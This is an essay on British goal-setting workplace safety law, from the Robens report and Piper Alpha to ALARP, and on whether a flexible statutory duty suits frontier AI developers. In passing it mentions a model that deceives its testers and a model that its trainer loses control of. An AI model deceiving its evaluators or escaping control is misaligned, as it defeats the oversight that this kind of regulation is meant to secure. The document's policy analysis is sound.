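In 1970 the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, then chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the law on safety at work. According to Sirrs (2016), in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, officials at first wanted only to revise and consolidate the statutes, but the project grew into a re-examination of the state's role.

History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* recounts that the Robens committee found "too much law of the wrong type". Nine main groups of statutes had nearly 500 sets of regulations under them, and much of the detail seemed irrelevant to the real problems. Under two of the main Acts, regulations had recently taken five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one had taken fifteen.

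The committee also blamed accidents on apathy. It thought that so much detailed law led people to treat safety as the inspectors' job. One MP said that anyone who had spent a fortnight in a steel works or car plant could have told the committee this in ten minutes (Hansard, 1973).

The Robens report proposed a single framework of law and a single national authority, as the employment secretary told the Commons (Hansard, 1972). The law would set goals, and responsibility would lie with "those who create the risks and those who work with them". The British Safety Council's *How Robens super charged the safety system* notes that the new authority was to replace six inspectorates.

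The 1974 Act carried out most of this. It created HSE and gave inspectors the power to order improvements or stop dangerous work immediately. Britain never relied on the general duty alone, because the old rules stayed in force until ministers could replace them with new regulations and approved codes of practice, which are easier to revise.

Critics thought Robens had misjudged employers. HSM's *Lesson in safety* (2022) recalls that the writer Patrick Kinnersly called it a "dangerous myth" that accidents would disappear if everyone pulled together. It adds that Robert Baldwin, in a book on rules and government, thought the Robens report had a "distorted" view of rules and enforcement. The objection is that employers pay for safety measures, but workers suffer the injuries when those measures are missing. It applies at least as well to AI developers, whose potential victims are mostly strangers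 to them.

### Piper Alpha

Offshore oil kept its detailed rules longer. In July 1988 workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. The platform's fire walls could not withstand an explosion.

Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, reported in 1990. He thought that many existing regulations imposed solutions instead of objectives and had fallen behind the technology. He also saw a danger that companies would put compliance ahead of safety. He recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, that new regulations mostly set objectives, and that the Health and Safety Executive take over offshore safety regulation from the Department of Energy. The government accepted all 106 of his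 recommendations.

Piper Alpha is weaker evidence against detailed rules than it first appears. Cullen also found that the department's inspections had been too superficial to be much use as a test of safety, and an inspector had visited the platform only weeks before the disaster. Good inspectors enforcing the old rules might have noticed that the system for handing over maintenance work was failing. One of the first reforms was also a detailed rule. In 1989, before Cullen had finished, the government required emergency shut-off valves on the pipelines connected to platforms, because gas from such pipelines had fed the fire.

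### The European challenge

The European Commission later argued that the British duty was too weak. A 1989 directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". It let governments limit employers' responsibility only for events that were unforeseeable or that nobody could have prevented even with all due care. The Commission objected that "so far as is reasonably practicable" also let British employers escape liability by showing that a precaution would have cost far too much.

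The European Court of Justice dismissed the case, *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), in June 2007, so the qualification remained in British law. The court held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording fell short of the directive's requirements. It considered only whether the Commission had proved a breach, not whether the British approach protected workers better than a stricter duty would have.

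### The injury record

Accidents at work killed 651 employees in Great Britain in 1974. By HSE's figures, yearly deaths had fallen by 73% by 2007, and reported non-fatal injuries by 70%. Supporters of the Act often cite these figures, but several other things could explain much of the decline.

The death rate among factory workers had already fallen by about 74% between the 1900s and the 1960s, under the detailed rules that Robens criticised, according to official figures quoted by Sirrs (2015). That is about 2% a year, compared with about 4% a year for deaths of all employees after 1974. The two figures measure different things, and Britain was also losing its most dangerous jobs, so the faster decline is less encouraging than it looks.

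Suppose half of a country's workers are in heavy industry, where 5 in 100,000 die at work each year, and the other half are in offices, where 1 in 100,000 does. The overall rate is 3 in 100,000. If heavy industry shrinks to a fifth of the workforce and the rest work in offices, the rate falls by 40%, to 1.8, even though no workplace has become safer.

The United States is a useful comparison because its 1970 safety law relied more on detailed federal standards than Britain's did. OSHA, the American regulator, puts worker deaths at about 38 a day in 1970 and 15 a day in 2023, a fall of about 60% while employment roughly doubled. Better machines and medicine probably helped reduce deaths in both countries.

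Accident counts also leave out harms that develop slowly, so a law can look successful for decades before those harms appear. HSE attributes more than 10,000 deaths a year to lung disease from past exposure at work, mostly to dust and asbestos.

The record is thinnest for disasters. No British platform has had one on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988. But if the old system would have produced one every 25 years on average, there would still have been about a 22% chance of no other in the following 38 years.

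Britain's economy has run on a flexible duty for 50 years while work has become much safer. This is not evidence that the duty caused the improvement, or that it works better than detailed rules.

### The argument applied to AI

The most obvious argument for flexible duties is that they can cover new technology without waiting for new rules. If a regulation for AI took five years to write, as regulations did under the old Factories Act, and developers replaced their models every three months, they would have replaced them 20 times before the regulation was finished. HSE says that the 1974 Act, as goal-setting law, applies whatever technology an employer uses. HSE could therefore ask an employer to assess the risk from an AI system without a new statute.

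The European Union's experience with its AI Act supports this point. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems largely by their intended use. By June 2023, the European Parliament wanted to add provisions for general-purpose AI and the large models behind it. Legislators were able to add rules for such models before the Act passed in 2024, but the draft had needed a major addition within about two years.

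A flexible duty still needs somebody to keep its guidance current. While an employer can look up how to guard a lathe, there is little guidance for a developer told only to do what is reasonably practicable about a model that deceives its testers, and new guidance could go out of date as quickly as a rule. The advantage of a flexible duty is that it binds the developer even while guidance is missing or out of date.

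Defenders also want to put the burden on whoever knows most. Carnegie UK (2024) argues in economic terms that a company will do too little to prevent harm to workers, customers and third parties because it does not bear the cost, and that a duty of care makes it take that cost into account. Carnegie UK calls the 1974 Act the model to follow, "proven effective and futureproofed". The injury record supports "futureproofed" better than "proven effective".

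British policy on AI does not yet follow this reasoning. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). HSE's statement covers AI at work and in workplace equipment. A warehouse that uses a frontier model must therefore assess the risk, although it did not train the model and cannot see the developer's test results. If those who create risks are best placed to control them, as HSE says, the main duty should fall on the developer.

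Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, propose something close to this, a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced developers. They point out that Britain has avoided regulating the development of frontier AI, as opposed to its use.

A flexible duty can also become stricter without anyone amending it. HSE hopes that as benchmarks for AI develop, the technology's risks will stop being novel and employers will manage them like any others. Suppose one developer learns to halt a misbehaving model within a minute, and the method spreads until regulators recognise it as good practice. A competitor that still takes three hours would then need a strong justification, even though it would comply with a fixed rule that allowed four hours.

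The strongest reply to ALARP's critics is that most of their objections also apply to the alternatives. Nobody can write a rule against an unidentified hazard. Fixed rules make compliance easier to check, but setting them requires the same uncertain estimates as setting a capability threshold, and officials know less about a model than its developer does. This reply does not answer objections about honesty, because a flexible duty gives a developer that wants a convenient answer more room to reach one.

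Courts can probably apply an open standard to AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, sees "no conceptual reason" why negligence law should not cover AI harms. The taskforce also expects outcomes to depend heavily on the facts, which makes the standard less helpful to a developer deciding what to do beforehand.

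### Reducing risk "as far as possible"

Some people would prefer a stricter duty that leaves out cost. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act proposed one, requiring makers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, call this unworkable, citing evidence from medical devices, where European law already used the same phrase.

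The international standard for managing risk in medical devices had treated the phrase as roughly equivalent to ALARP, so manufacturers could consider cost. The European Commission objected in 2010, and a revised version for Europe ruled out "economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices then complained that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost analysis in a separate document.

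An AI developer would face the same difficulty. It could always test a model for another month or hire another hundred reviewers, so it has to stop somewhere. If the law forbids it to mention cost, it has a reason to hide why it stopped. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore prefer the European Parliament's amendments, which allowed for reasonableness and for weighing costs and benefits. Under those amendments, a company would have to defend its stopping point openly.

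Their evidence consists mainly of complaints and consultants' advice. It shows that manufacturers found the stricter wording awkward, not that patients came to more harm. They also do not think reasonableness is enough by itself. Deciding which risks are acceptable involves value judgements, so they want detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and a real say for the people affected. The final Act requires risks to be reduced as far as "technically feasible", wording that still does not mention cost.

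### What a flexible duty relies on

Flexible duties worked in British industry alongside institutions that Robens and Parliament created or could take for granted. The first was an inspectorate that could judge the quality of an argument. For frontier AI, Britain has split the inspectorate's role between the AI Security Institute, which has the expertise, and HSE, which has the powers. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that MPs feared regulators had too little money to hold leading developers to account, and that the institute had reportedly been unable to examine some companies' models before release.

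A flexible duty also needs shared good practice, or its vague terms leave each company to set its own standard. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) describes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. There is more agreement on basic precautions, such as checking whether a test environment can reach the internet.

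The Robens committee relied heavily on workers. Barrett and James (1981), in *How Real is Worker Involvement in Health and Safety?*, explain that it saw their involvement as the remedy for apathy. Since 1978, recognised unions have been able to appoint safety representatives, who may inspect the workplace and investigate accidents. A miner who thinks a roof is unsafe has a strong reason to say so, because it may fall on him. An AI developer's staff know its models well, but most of the people a model might harm work elsewhere. Employees may also own shares in the company, which could discourage them from raising concerns. Stronger whistleblower protection would help employees who want to speak up, but it would give the public no representative inside the company.

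The last requirement is that the state can punish the company. A witness told the Queensland Parliament (2018) that Robens's approach amounted to companies auditing themselves, backed by deterrence. English sentencing guidelines suggest fines of up to £10 million for the worst safety offences by large companies, and courts may go higher for very large ones. If a safeguard costs £50 million and a developer that leaves it out has a 10% chance of a £10 million fine, the expected fine is £1 million, so breaking the law saves £49 million on average. An order to stop would be a better deterrent. If the model earned £20 million a day, a week's suspension would cost the developer £140 million.

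British regulators could use such an order only against a company within their jurisdiction, and most leading developers are American or Chinese. Britain could make the duty a condition of selling a model in the country, and most companies would probably comply rather than lose the market. But this would do little about a model that someone trains abroad, never sells in Britain and loses control of.

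### *Guardrails for growth*

A committee of MPs has now recommended a duty on developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) appeared on 18 November. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for frontier AI, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment, to see models before release or to make companies report incidents. It thought no single approach would be enough and suggested five:

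- targeted laws against known risks
- "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm"
- a framework of digital rights
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models
- an international convention on AI safety

The first gap the committee lists is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The committee wants the government to decide this and to answer to Parliament for it. British safety law already combines such limits with a flexible duty. HSE publishes limits on tolerable risk, and the duty to reduce risk further applies below them.

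If Parliament gave developers an unqualified duty to prevent harm, every harm would be a breach, however careful the developer had been. This is the same problem that a duty worded "as far as possible" would have. Adding "reasonably practicable" would limit the duty with a phrase that British courts have interpreted since 1949, but it would also bring in the disputes about gross disproportion. Parliament could avoid some of those disputes by stating in the Act how heavily to weigh safety against cost.

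The government does not normally reply to a committee's report for two months, which would mean January 2027. Before publication, Narayan (2026) had told the committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November, in an exchange published by the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham set out four principles:

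- People must stay in control of AI and be able to intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, possibly based inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage risk.
- AI should be a force for good.

Burnham presented these principles as the start of an international conversation before Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Byrne replied that they echoed much of the committee's report. Independent experts inside the companies could make up for some of the missing inspectors. But a principle does not create a legal duty, and the experts could not enforce anything unless Parliament gave someone the power to do so.

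### Fixed limits alongside a flexible duty

Legislators do not have to choose between rules and a flexible duty. Several older laws use both.

| Field | Fixed part | Flexible part |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation at British workplaces | A worker's dose may not normally exceed 20 millisieverts a year | The employer must reduce doses further so far as is reasonably practicable |
| Asbestos in Britain | A ban on new use | Employers must reduce exposure to asbestos already in buildings so far as is reasonably practicable |
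| American workplaces | Detailed federal standards | Employers must deal with other recognised hazards that could cause serious harm |

Under the radiation rules, if a worker would receive 25 millisieverts a year, the employer must reduce the dose whatever the cost, because it exceeds the limit. A dose of 5 is within the limit, but if moving a cheap shield would reduce it to 2, the flexible duty requires the employer to move the shield.

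Parliament's human rights committee has proposed combining a ban with broader duties for AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single regulator with enforcement powers. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the committee wants to give developers duties of due diligence and ban AI that infers people's emotions. The ban would rule out that one use for everybody, and the duties would cover uses that the committee had not thought of.

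A combination would also answer part of the opposing case. In a letter to the US Senate in September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)) and other advocacy groups argued that companies had broken the public's trust too often to be allowed to set their own safety rules. They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. A mixed law could provide both, but the groups might still object to the flexible part, since the developer would be the first to judge what else was reasonable.

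Fixed limits are harder to choose for AI than for radiation. A badge measures a radiation worker's dose, but no instrument measures the yearly chance that a model will help to cause a disaster. A limit on that chance would restart the argument over estimates. Regulators would do better to set fixed rules for things an inspector can check, such as how quickly a company can halt a model, whether its tests are cut off from the internet and how soon it reports an incident.

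Even a sensible limit can weaken the flexible duty. A developer that met an official limit for AI could argue, like the ordinary employers in *Baker*, that it was entitled to rely on that limit. Parliament could prevent this by stating that meeting the limit is no defence to a charge of failing to take a further reasonably practicable measure.

Fixed requirements are most useful where a developer cannot correct a mistake later. The owner of a chemical plant has to consider any better safeguard invented later, but a developer that has published an open model can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible release as one of its ten gaps. Before such a release, a regulator could require specified tests and an independent review, even if the developer considered them grossly disproportionate.
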